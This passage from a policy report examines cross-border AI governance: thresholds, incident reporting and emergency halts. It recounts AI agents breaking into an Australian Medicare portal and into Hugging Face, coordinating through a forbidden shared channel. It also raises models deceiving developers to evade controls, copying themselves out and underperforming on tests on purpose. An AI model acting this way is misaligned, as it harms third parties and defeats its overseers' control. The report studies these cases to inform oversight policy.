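The Commission's case looks strongest for models that were already on sale or that staff were using for ordinary work, and weakest for a model that had never left testing. If the Commission loses on models still in testing, a developer could run its riskiest tests before release without having to give the EU an assessment of them. If it wins, American developers might have to answer to the Commission for experiments on servers in the United States. Even then, the Commission could fine developers and limit their sales in the EU, but it could not stop a test in California.

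The AI Office also has a small staff for this work. About 40 of its 140 employees worked on AI safety in June 2026, according to Agence Europe. It can call on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, chaired by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who also helps lead the World Internet Conference's AI safety programme. The panel held a special meeting about loss-of-control incidents on 9 October, according to the European Commission.

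### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has written the first binding international treaty on AI. Parties must make sure that the development and use of AI are consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must provide remedies for people whose rights AI systems violate, assess and reduce risks, and consider whether some uses need a ban or a moratorium.

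These duties fall on states. For companies not acting on a government's behalf, each party can either apply the treaty's obligations or take "other appropriate measures". The EU has declared that it will apply the obligations to private companies through the AI Act, so the treaty would add little to a developer's duties there.

A party does not have to apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, but those activities must still comply with international law. The convention does not cover national defence. It also mostly excludes research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A test in which an agent broke into private records could plausibly meet that condition. The convention is clearer on this point than the AI Act.

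The Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is not yet in force. As of 23 October 2026, it had 21 signatories, including the United States, but only the EU had ratified it, according to the Dutch government's treaty database. China has not signed. The treaty needs five ratifications, including at least three by member states of the Council of Europe, and takes effect at least three months after that. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three. Even if four more signatories ratified in December 2026, the treaty could not take effect before April 2027.

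### How compute thresholds age

A fixed compute threshold covers a smaller share of capable models as developers learn to train them more efficiently. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Anson Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimates that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, after about 15 months a developer could match a model trained at California's threshold of 10^26 operations while staying below the EU's threshold of 10^25. The true rate is uncertain and probably differs between abilities, but even at threefold a year this would take only about 25 months.

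Some frontier models already fall below the American thresholds. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 operations. The figure includes training done after a model's initial training, according to a post by backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov points out that Anthropic's largest models may still have used more.

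This matters most for duties that apply to each model separately. One model trained with more than 10^26 operations is enough to make Anthropic a frontier developer in California, but the law does not require a release report for its models below that threshold, however capable they are. A company with only efficient models might not be covered by the law at all.

Legislators could lower the threshold every year. California requires its technology department to review the definitions annually, and the Commission can change the EU's figure without a new law. But dividing the threshold by six each year would soon cover many smaller developers whose models pose little risk, because the amount of computation does not show what a model can do. A lower threshold also would not address abilities that a model gains after training, for example when its developer gives it better tools or more time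 to reason.

### Capability thresholds

Legal duties could instead depend on what a model can do. Developers already use capability thresholds in their own safety frameworks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives the example of a model that could help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use CBRN weapons. To test for this, evaluators might ask novices to work through a simulation of the main steps, some with the model and some without, and compare the two groups' success rates.

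A capability threshold would not go out of date when training became cheaper, and it could also cover a small model that had acquired a dangerous ability through distillation. But capabilities are hard to measure. METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing scale measures capability in equal units, so a ten-point gain on a benchmark may mean a large improvement at one level and a small one at another. This is a serious problem for measuring the pace of progress, but it matters less for a legal threshold, which needs only a reliable test of whether a model can do a specific dangerous thing.

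Pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, is a more exact measure. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November 2026 that developers adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and cross each one only when they are good enough at understanding and monitoring their models. Kaplan supports work on shared measures but warns that loss has drawbacks as a basis for limits. Pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and write code. A developer could therefore make a model much better at hacking without changing its pretraining loss.

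Capability tests also come late. A company can estimate a model's training computation before the run starts, but it can test the model's abilities only once a version exists, and by then its staff may already be using it. A model might also do worse on purpose. The most practical rule would probably use a fairly low compute threshold as a first filter, then capability tests to decide which models need stricter safeguards. The AI Act comes closest to this, since the Commission can apply the Act's stricter rules to a capable model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations, provided it knows the model exists.

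### Recognising each other's tests

Governments could keep their own laws and agree to accept test results from abroad. A developer would then test a model once, for example for hacking ability, and submit the same result in Brussels, Sacramento and Tokyo. Each government would still decide what to do about the result. This would save developers and testers a lot of repeated work and help countries that have no testing institute.

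California already allows a narrow form of recognition. Its emergency services office can accept compliance with an equivalent federal standard for reporting incidents. Recognition between countries can take many years, as it did for medicines. The EU and the United States signed a mutual recognition agreement in 1998, but their arrangement for accepting each other's inspections of medicine factories became fully operational only in 2019, after each side had assessed the other's inspectors.

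Recognition would be harder for AI. Governments would first need the shared test protocol that the Network still lacks, and for CBRN risks they would have to trust the results of secret tests. If one country's institute were seen as lenient, developers would have a reason to test there.

Close partners could start by accepting each other's results on less sensitive tests and let each government repeat a sample of those tests. Accepting results would not help with a model that a company used only internally, unless some government had the power to require a test.

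## Detecting and reporting an incident that crosses borders

Tests before release will miss some dangerous behaviour, and outsiders may not have tested a model that is still in development. When such a model does harm abroad, the foreign government can respond only once it knows about the harm. An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or failure of an AI system causes harm, and a near miss is an event that almost causes harm. Usually, the developer notices the incident, classifies it and reports it to a regulator at home. Somebody then warns the country where the harm occurred, and technical staff in both countries fix the security flaw and look for other victims.

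Some large developers must report certain serious incidents to a regulator, and the EU also requires them to track such incidents. But the frontier AI laws of California, New York and the EU do not require anyone to warn affected countries elsewhere or help them respond. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website, and the Australian government did not hear about it until September.

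### The breach of the Medicare portal

The agent was an internal version without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and its task was to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. Services Australia, which runs the site, learned of this from OpenAI 12 weeks later.

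The dates below come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament in November.

| Date in 2026 (Australian Eastern time) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | 54 |
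| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September, 2.12 pm | The agency's cybersecurity team finds the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The team confirms the vulnerability | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office, the AI Safety Institute and national cybersecurity officials know | 92 |

Most of the delay seems to have come before anyone at OpenAI noticed the breach. The company found it in a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". A reporting deadline would not have shortened this part of the delay, because a company cannot report a breach it has not detected.

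OpenAI was also slow to recognise its agents' breach of Hugging Face that summer. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI asked it, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. An internal monitoring tool raised an alert on 19 July. OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible on 20 July and publicly admitted responsibility a day later, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The company conceded that some early signals could have triggered a faster response.

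In the Australian case, OpenAI waited at least 29 days after learning of the incident to report it. One likely reason for the difference from the Hugging Face case is that Hugging Face had already announced its breach and people were looking for the culprit, while nobody in Australia was looking for one.

OpenAI then sent its warning to an address for cybersecurity tips from the public. The agency checked that inbox once a day and took almost 36 hours to find the message, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). Services Australia also has a security operations centre that works around the clock, and a call to it would probably have got an answer that night.

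The email was fairly informative. It explained that a model had found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password, had read parts of internal files and had created a small test file. OpenAI had found no evidence that the model accessed patient records or kept its access, and it offered a briefing and supporting evidence. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese later called the effect on personal privacy minor. But Bot Mutiny's blog post *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) cites a Guardian report that the model had also got into three other systems.

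The Australian government was slow too. Its cybersecurity staff took until 15 September to confirm the flaw, and the news took about four more days to reach the prime minister's office. Services Australia has often been slow to report its own data breaches. According to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*, an audit found that the agency took 50 days or more to report 117 of the 165 breaches it had disclosed to the privacy regulator since 2018.

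### A security flaw or a rogue agent

Part of the trouble was that OpenAI described the event as a security vulnerability and reported it through the usual channel for vulnerabilities. The agency treated it as one, so technicians checked the flaw and began to fix it. Unlike an ordinary vulnerability, a foreign company's agent breaking into a government system without being told to probably needs a minister's attention, even if it takes nothing valuable.

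The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* similarly found that the government's procedures worked well for malicious hacking but could not identify a novel incident like this one. Officials were unsure how novel it was, so they did not consider the wider implications early on. The review also called the timeliness and method of OpenAI's first disclosure inadequate.

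Developers have a similar difficulty. After Reuters reported on a different case, which OpenAI called the "wiki incident", the company said that the industry had no clear standard for reporting misalignment, meaning model behaviour that its developers did not intend. Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* quotes the statement, in which OpenAI also said it needed to expand its disclosure practices. The lack of a standard is a problem, but it doesn't excuse the delay in Australia, because OpenAI did not need a theory of misalignment to know that its software had entered someone else's server.

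### The missing duty

California's law was already in force in June 2026 but probably did not require a report. Its definition of a critical safety incident mostly depends on death, physical injury or a catastrophe, defined as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An agent that quietly copies files from a foreign statistics portal does not clearly fit any of these criteria.

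The law did not cover the breach of Hugging Face either, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the law, called this a mistake. OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked California in August to strengthen it, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

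Australian law did not fill the gap. Its privacy rules require an organisation to report breaches of personal information that it holds, and its infrastructure rules require operators to report attacks on their own systems. These duties fall on the victim, which in this case did not know about the break-in. Criminal law can punish a break-in, but it does not require anyone to report it.

The missing duty was therefore for the developer to warn the system's owner, and the government of the owner's country, within a fixed time of discovering the breach. A duty to detect breaches sooner would have mattered even more, because 54 of the 83 days before OpenAI's email had passed by the time the company made its internal record. Developers could be required to monitor agents with internet access, during training as well as after release, and to keep records that let them trace an intrusion.

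Australia plans to create at least the first duty. On 10 November Albanese announced mandatory reporting of AI security breaches, independent evaluation of frontier models and a new regulator that will be able to impose "significant penalties", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The review itself recommends only that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", and EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that accepting the recommendations created no new duty and set no start date. The government intends to introduce legislation in 2027.

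The review also suggests protecting companies that report early, with rules modelled on Australia's "limited use" rules, which restrict how regulators can use what a company tells the cybersecurity agency about an attack. This could lead companies to report sooner, because their lawyers often advise saying as little as possible after a breach. The protection should not cover liability for the harm itself, or a company could escape responsibility for a careless test by reporting it promptly. The review keeps protection for reporting separate from liability for harm, since it also asks officials to consider a criminal offence for developers that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent a model's harmful conduct.

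An Australian law would require companies to report incidents to Australia. OpenAI has reasons to comply, including its part in a large data centre near Sydney. If the next agent breaks into a hospital in a country where the developer has no office and few customers, that country will have much less influence over the developer.

### Reporting deadlines

The table compares the main deadlines for frontier AI with two from other fields. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) also gives New York's deadline as 72 hours and California's as 15 days.

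| Rule | Deadline | Who receives the report | Must someone warn other affected countries? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's frontier AI law | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | State emergency office, or a suitable public authority for urgent risks | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident occurred | New York State | No |
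| EU AI Act and its code of practice | "Without undue delay" under the Act; 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No |
| EU cybersecurity directive (NIS2) | Early warning within 24 hours, fuller notice within 72 | National cybersecurity authority or response team | Generally yes, but only within the EU |
| Nuclear early notification convention | "Forthwith" | Affected states, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency | Yes |

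Illinois's frontier AI law also includes incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). In the Paris Call, a declaration of November 2026, six governments and ten companies promised to share alerts about serious incidents but set no deadline.

The EU AI Act requires American developers that sell frontier models in the EU to report incidents to the EU's AI Office. But it treats the AI Office as the regulator of the EU market. If OpenAI reported an attack on an Australian agency, the Act would not oblige the AI Office to tell the Australian government. California's law allows the state's emergency office to pass reports to the federal government and other state bodies, but does not require it to contact anyone abroad.

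If these laws had covered the Medicare breach and OpenAI had discovered it on 12 August, the company would have had to report it to New York by 15 August and to California by 27 August. The code of practice allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, so a report to the AI Office would have been due by 17 August. All three deadlines fall well before the email of 10 September, and officials in Albany, Sacramento and Brussels could have known about the breach for weeks while Services Australia left the flaw open.

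When a reporting deadline starts to run matters as much as how long it is. A developer that takes a month to decide whether an event counts as an incident could still meet New York's 72-hour deadline. Starting the deadline when the developer has reasonable grounds to suspect an incident would leave less room for delay, but it would also produce more false alarms.

### What a delay can cost

A delay of hours can matter if harm grows quickly. If the harm from an incident doubled every six hours, as it might if an agent kept copying itself to new servers, it would grow 16-fold in 24 hours and 4,096-fold in 72 hours. In the 36 hours that OpenAI's email went unread, it would grow about 60-fold. The six-hour doubling time is an assumption and does not come from any real incident.

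The formula soon becomes unrealistic. Over California's 15 days, it gives 60 doublings, which would multiply the harm by more than a billion billion, but the agent would run out of servers long before then. The result also depends heavily on the assumed rate. If harm doubled every six days, it would grow by about 40% in 72 hours and less than sixfold in 15 days.

No one has reported that the Medicare breach spread like this. The agent got in and took some data, and the main risk from the delay was that another attacker could have used the same flaw.

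A single deadline therefore suits some incidents badly. A short one makes companies report before they understand what happened, while a long one gives a spreading incident time to get out of control. The EU's cybersecurity directive deals with this by requiring a brief warning first and the details later. An AI rule could do the same, with a first message within hours that states only which system is affected, what the agent did and whether it is still active.

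### The OECD's common reporting framework

A common reporting form would help regulators compare their cases with those of other countries, even if their laws defined incidents differently. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, published one in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (2025). Its 29 criteria cover matters such as what happened, how severe the harm was, whom it affected and what the AI system was doing. The framework is separate from the OECD's incident monitor.

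The OECD distinguishes an incident, which has caused harm, from a hazard, which could plausibly cause harm. One official might record the Medicare breach as an incident because the agent entered a government system without permission, while another might record it as a hazard because the agent apparently took no personal data. A country that collected only incident reports could miss hazards, which may be the more useful warnings.

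The framework is voluntary and sets no deadline. It does not specify which foreign office a company should contact or require a government to pass a report on. It would have helped OpenAI write a clearer email but would not have made the company send it in August. China is not an OECD member, but it could adopt the same fields without joining.

### The US-China incident channel

China and the United States, the two countries with the most frontier developers, agreed in September 2026 to set up their own communication channel. Both governments issued statements on 26 September, after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington. ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026), an Associated Press report, paraphrases the agreement as "a communication mechanism" for AI-related incidents, "to discuss related risks and benefits", with a separate dialogue on AI due in November. The Chinese statement was a page long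 and gave few details. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that American officials had announced plans for an incident line before the leaders met, and that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

The wording does not make clear whether the channel is for emergencies or for discussing risks and benefits. Both uses are valuable, but they need different staff and rules. An emergency line needs someone who can answer at any hour and reach people with the power to act, while discussing risks and benefits is work for officials who meet every few months.

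The published descriptions mention no trigger that would oblige either side to call, no office that would answer and no time limit for a reply. They also do not show that the channel is operating, because the governments announced only that they would set it up. It is unclear whether the November dialogue took place.

Even when a line exists, the other side may not answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter jet shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary, according to the Pentagon. Regular test calls and lower-level contacts might make this less likely, because the two sides would have spoken before a crisis began. The same September statements promised a memorandum on crisis communication between the two militaries, which suggests that both governments see the problem.

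Even a well-run channel would depend on developers reporting incidents to their own governments. Suppose an American developer's AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital's computers during a test. The White House could not warn Beijing unless the developer had told someone in the US government, and no general federal law requires developers to do so. The channel is also bilateral, so it would not have helped Australia.

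### The nuclear precedent

States solved a similar problem after the Chernobyl disaster. Reactor 4 exploded on 26 April 1986. Monitors at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden detected the radiation on the morning of 28 April, and the Soviet government announced the accident only that evening. Five months after the explosion, states adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It could take effect as early as October 1986 because only three states had to accept it first.

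The convention applies when radioactive material escapes, or is likely to, and could cross a border in amounts that matter for safety in another state. The state responsible must notify the countries that are or may be affected, and the IAEA, of the accident's nature, time and exact location. It must then supply details such as the likely cause, the weather and the measurements taken nearby, and respond promptly to requests for more. Every party must name a contact point that is always available. The International Health Regulations impose a comparable duty to report disease outbreaks.

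This is much more than the public descriptions of the US-China channel contain, but it still leaves a state a lot of discretion. "Forthwith" sets no deadline in hours, the state itself first judges whether an accident could matter to other countries, and there is no fine for failing to notify them. Notification of accidents with nuclear weapons is voluntary.

An AI version of the treaty would also need each party to pass a domestic law requiring developers to report to it, because private companies run most frontier models, whereas the Soviet state ran the Chernobyl reactor in 1986. The affected countries would be harder to predict, because wind direction helps predict where fallout will spread but not which systems an AI agent will reach. The trigger could be unauthorised access to a system in another country, or the loss of control of an agent that can reach one, so a government would not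 have to wait for proof of injury.

The biggest difference between nuclear accidents and AI incidents is how easily other countries can detect them. Radiation sets off alarms abroad, so a government that hides an accident will probably be found out within days, which gives it a reason to report the accident first. An AI agent can enter a foreign server, copy some files and leave without anyone noticing, as happened at Services Australia. A notification treaty for AI would therefore rely much more on developers' honesty, unless inspectors or independent evaluators could see developers' records of what their agents did.

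### A rapid response network of AI safety institutes

A scandal over images made by Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, led to a proposal for faster cooperation. From December 2025, users got Grok to "undress" real people in photographs, including children, and it generated thousands of sexualised images an hour. Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like* describes a scattered response. Malaysia and Indonesia banned the chatbot, Britain's communications regulator opened an investigation, French authorities raided the social network X's Paris offices, and the European Commission ordered X to preserve documents. xAI then blocked such images in the countries where they were illegal.

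The article proposes a standing network of AI safety institutes, including China's, that would have to exchange incident data within 24 to 48 hours of an AI harm crossing a border. Governments would also sign notification agreements that require each to act within its own legal powers when another reports a serious harm. The article suggests a minimum response that every signatory could manage, and argues that these agreements could be working within months, without a new treaty organisation.

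Grok is a poor example of the problem this would solve. The images were on a public website, and regulators on several continents reacted within days. They lacked the power to act outside their own countries and a common rule about what xAI had to stop doing. Exchanging data within 48 hours would not have given them either. The obligation to respond might have helped, depending on how much it required at minimum.

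The proposal suits the Medicare breach better, because the affected government lacked information. But OpenAI knew about the breach in August, and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear about it until nine days after the company's email. An agreement among institutes would have changed nothing in those weeks unless developers also had to report to one of them. Few governments could contribute much to the network today, because most of those the World Internet Conference assessed lack stable arrangements for reporting incidents.

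The institutes also may not be the right bodies for this task. They do not run emergency services, most cannot give companies orders, and none can make a binding promise for its government. The article's proposal would build on the existing Network, which includes neither China nor India. In September, the White House asked American companies to withhold new models from the British institute, which suggests that even allies might resist sharing sensitive incident data with each other.

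Other parts of government already do some of this work. The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime requires each party to keep a contact point open around the clock for urgent help with investigations, and national computer emergency teams exchange technical warnings about attacks. The article notes that the convention's network serves only member states and law enforcement. Extending such arrangements to AI incidents may be quicker than turning testing institutes into emergency centres.

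The institutes would be more useful in the shared technical response, where knowledge of AI agents matters. After a breach like the one in Australia, investigators need a full record of the agent's actions, the version of the model and its tools, and the addresses it connected from. With these they can search other systems for the same traces and judge whether the agent might do it again. OpenAI voluntarily offered Services Australia supporting evidence. A notification agreement could make this mandatory, with the first alert going to a security team that is on duty and a copy going to the institute.

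The article exaggerates how slow treaties are, though impatience with them is understandable. It refers to a "decade-long ratification arc" that created the IAEA, but President Eisenhower proposed the agency in December 1953 and its statute took effect in July 1957. The early notification convention entered into force six months after the Chernobyl explosion. Governments moved that fast because radioactive dust had already fallen on much of Europe, and no AI incident so far has alarmed them as much.

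## Deciding on an emergency halt

An emergency halt is a temporary, coordinated stop to specified AI training, research or deployment in more than one country. No international body has a procedure for ordering one, so in a crisis governments would have to agree on a procedure while also deciding whether to halt.

Suppose a company in country A runs AI agents in data centres in A and B, and officials in country C find that the agents have broken into the computers of C's electricity grid. The company believes it has fixed the problem, but the officials do not. The table lists what the governments would need to have settled beforehand.

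| Question | What it means in this case |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Is a break-in enough, or does there have to be a blackout? |
| Standard of evidence | Are C's server logs enough, or must the company's records confirm them? |
| Who may raise the alarm | Only A, or also C, a testing institute or an employee? |
| Who decides | A's government, a group of states or a committee? |
| Voting rule | Can A block the halt alone? |
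| Scope | These agents, all of the company's agents, or similar agents everywhere? |
| Legal force | Must A and B order the company to stop, or is the decision only advice? |
| Expiry | Does the halt lapse by itself, or last until someone lifts it? |

Who should be able to raise an alarm depends on what the alarm triggers. Letting many people raise one is fairly safe if it leads only to a meeting within hours, but if it stops a company's work, a rival government has a reason to raise false alarms. A wide halt is more likely to include the dangerous work but also stops more harmless work, so it needs better evidence or an earlier expiry date.

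Chatham House, a London think tank, recommends that states draft agreements before a crisis and keep them ready. Its example is the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which limits a group of gases used in refrigeration. An American-led draft existed years before there was enough political support to adopt it. But the amendment took effect only in 2019. A ready text can shorten negotiations but does little to speed ratification, so a halt agreement would have to be in force before the emergency.

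### Triggers and how they misfire

A trigger is a condition, fixed in advance, that starts a notification, a meeting or a halt. The World Internet Conference proposes joint action when "potential catastrophic or strategic risks are identified". That wording is too vague for a trigger, because governments could argue for weeks about whether anyone had identified such a risk.

A capability trigger depends on what a model can do in a test. For example, states might agree to act once a model breaks into a set of well-defended test computers in at least half of its attempts. Chance alone can produce the wrong result. With ten independent attempts, a model whose true success rate is 40% will reach five successes about 37% of the time, and a model whose true rate is 60% will fall short about 17% of the time. With 100 attempts, both error rates fall to 3% or less. Extra attempts do not help if the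 model is doing badly on purpose.

A capability trigger can also fire correctly but lead to the wrong response. A model that is very good at finding software flaws can help defenders, as Claude Mythos Preview helped Mozilla, and a general halt would take it away from them too.

An incident trigger depends on something that has already happened, such as an AI agent getting into a government computer abroad without permission. The Medicare breach would have met this condition, but Australia learned of it 83 days later, far too late for a halt to prevent the break-in. An incident trigger can also halt the wrong developer, if investigators blame it for an attack that criminals carried out with ordinary tools. And the trigger may never fire when harm builds up through thousands of small events.

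A loss-of-control trigger depends on whether the people running a system can still direct and stop it. Its exact wording would have determined whether it covered the agents that breached Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI had meant them to work separately, but they began to communicate through a shared message space they were not allowed to use. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research found that about 1,200 agents joined it and about 700 took part in the attack, according to Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026). OpenAI stopped the evaluations on 19 July after a security alert. The incident would have met a trigger that required agents to have left their permitted limits, but not one that required the operator to be unable to stop them, because OpenAI could.

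A loss-of-control trigger could fire by mistake if a network fault kept a shutdown command from reaching a harmless system. Nobody has decided how to classify some other cases. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) gives the example of a model that copies itself out of its developer's computers but then fails to improve itself. Such a model is out of control but perhaps not very dangerous yet.

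Given these differences, the triggers should probably have different consequences. A test result usually leaves time to meet before deciding on a halt. An incident calls for a notice and an investigation, and for a halt if the system involved is still running. The case for halting before investigating is strongest when there is evidence that an operator has lost control of a system with internet access.

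### When a halt is worth its cost

A simple rule compares what a halt would save with what it would cost. Let p be the chance that the danger is real, L the loss if it is, and e the share of that loss that a halt would prevent. The expected saving is p × e × L. If halting costs C, governments should halt when

p × e × L > C.

With invented values of C = 10, L = 1,000 and e = 0.5, the threshold is p = 10 / (0.5 × 1,000) = 0.02, so a 2% chance of real danger is enough to justify a halt. A committee that required more than 50% certainty, as a civil court might, would refuse a halt at p = 40%, even though the expected saving is 200 and the cost is 10. The standard of evidence should therefore depend on the stakes, and for severe dangers it should be much lower than most officials would find comfortable.

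States would dispute every term, though:

- There is little past experience from which to estimate p, and much of the evidence sits with the developer. A government that has seen secret test results may be unable to show them to the others.
- The value of e depends on who else stops. If a rival developer is a month behind and carries on, halting the leader may only delay the danger. If e is 0.05 instead of 0.5, the threshold rises from 2% to 20%.
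- Estimates of L run from a bad week for some companies to human extinction. At L = 1,000,000 the threshold is 0.002%, and almost any alarming rumour would justify a halt. Sceptics could fairly object that such a rule no longer distinguishes between good and bad evidence.
- C includes lost revenue, which a company can estimate, and lost military or commercial advantage, which a government may exaggerate or refuse to discuss. It also includes harm to people who rely on the system, such as patients in a hospital that uses it.

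Governments could agree on all four numbers and still disagree about the halt, because its costs and benefits are divided differently among countries. Suppose 20 states would share the loss of 1,000 equally, at 50 each, but the state where the developer is based would bear 8 of the halt's 10 units of cost. A halt is worthwhile for that state only if p is above 8 / (0.5 × 50), or 32%. Each of the other 19 bears about 0.1 of the cost, so its threshold is about 0.4%. If everyone agreed that p was 5%, those 19 states would want a halt, but the only state with direct authority over the developer would not.

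### Voting, experts and automatic halts

Requiring every state to agree protects each one from an unwelcome order, but it makes action unlikely. If ten states each independently agree with probability 0.9, the probability that all ten agree is 0.9^10, or about 35%. For a 90% chance of unanimity, each state would have to be about 99% likely to agree.

A lower voting threshold makes it easier to call a halt in a real emergency, but it also makes a false alarm more likely to cause one. The table uses two invented figures, a 0.9 probability that each state votes for a halt when the danger is real and a 0.2 probability when it is not.

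| Votes needed out of ten | Chance of a halt if the danger is real | Chance of a halt if it is a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | Almost zero |
| 7 | 98.7% | 0.1% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.6% |
| 1 | Almost 100% | 89% |

On these numbers, requiring six or seven votes is far better than either extreme. But the calculation assumes that states decide independently, and allies often don't. If the ten states formed two blocs of five, and each bloc voted as one with the same 0.9 probability, a six-vote majority would need both blocs. The chance of a halt in a real emergency would then be 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, the same as these two blocs would produce under a unanimity rule. Majority voting would therefore help much less than the table suggests if states were divided into American and Chinese camps. A state that hosts the developer could also be outvoted and ignore the result.

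A standing committee of experts could meet faster than ministers and would know the subject before the crisis. Its members could reasonably estimate p and e, but they have no special authority on how much economic damage a country should accept to avoid a disaster, so it makes sense for them to advise and for a politically accountable person to decide. The EU already has part of this arrangement. Under the AI Act, its scientific panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" about a dangerous model, and the Commission decides what to do.

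The fastest option is a provisional halt that starts automatically and lapses unless someone renews it. Chatham House recommends similar emergency powers at the national level, which would take effect under predefined conditions and allow temporary restrictions on AI systems, subject to court oversight and strict transparency. It considers consensus-based international forums too slow to act during an emergency, although they can prepare common language and red lines in advance.

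A short halt is easier to justify because it costs less. Suppose the cost of 10 in the earlier example is for a 30-day halt, so three days cost 1. If investigators can find out within those three days whether the danger is real, governments need to extend the halt only if it is, and the threshold for starting one falls from 2% to about 0.2%. This assumes that waiting three days to halt the system would be too late. If there is time to wait, governments can investigate first and leave the system running.

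Stock exchanges have used automatic halts for decades. In the United States, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 share index stops trading for 15 minutes, and this happened four times in March 2020. The trigger works because everyone can see the index and nobody has to interpret it, but AI has no equivalent number.

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker on 4 January 2016, and regulators suspended it after it closed the market early on two of the first four trading days. Investors seem to have rushed to sell before the market could close. An AI developer that saw a halt coming might similarly rush to finish a training run or publish a model's weights. A trigger that developers can see approaching therefore needs some rule against this.

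### The World Health Organization's Emergency Committee

The International Health Regulations, which bind nearly every country, contain the most developed procedure for declaring a worldwide emergency. It works in five steps:

1. A state that finds an unusual outbreak has 48 hours to assess it using four questions, such as whether the disease could spread abroad. If the answer to at least two is yes, it has 24 hours to notify the World Health Organization (WHO).
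2. WHO can also act on other information, such as press reports. It asks the state to confirm them, and the state owes a first reply within 24 hours.
3. WHO's director-general calls an Emergency Committee of experts from a standing roster. At least one should be a nominee of the affected state, which can also present its own case.
4. The committee gives its advice. The director-general then decides alone whether there is a "public health emergency of international concern".
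5. The director-general issues temporary recommendations. They lapse after three months unless WHO renews them.

This answers most of the questions in the first table. The four questions let a state act without first agreeing on a probability. No government has a veto, because one named person decides. Since September 2025, amended regulations have also let the director-general declare a more serious "pandemic emergency".

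COVID-19 tested the procedure. On 31 December 2019, WHO's office in China picked up a notice about pneumonia cases in Wuhan. WHO asked the Chinese government about it the next day and got information on 3 January. The Emergency Committee met on 22 and 23 January and split roughly in half, so the director-general did not declare an emergency. Some members disliked having no intermediate level of alert. The committee met again on 30 January, and the director-general then declared an emergency.

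WHO declared the emergency 30 days after the notice. In the week between the two meetings, confirmed cases in its daily reports rose from 581 to 7,818, partly because testing increased. An independent panel that reviewed the response in 2021 thought WHO could have declared the emergency at the first meeting. But the panel also called February 2020 a lost month, because many governments waited after the declaration to see what would happen. An earlier declaration might therefore have changed little.

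WHO could not make states act. Its recommendations are advice, and the regulations contain no penalty for ignoring them. The committee advised against restricting travel, and dozens of countries restricted it anyway. A state that goes further than WHO recommends is supposed to explain why, but WHO cannot overrule it.

An AI version could copy the roster, the single decision-maker and the automatic expiry. It would need to be faster and to have an intermediate alert level, so that a divided committee had an option between declaring an emergency and doing nothing. The lack of legal force would matter more than it does in health, because a government that ignores advice on a virus still has its own reasons to protect its population, whereas complying with a halt would mainly mean stopping something the government benefits from.

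### The Security Council and the veto

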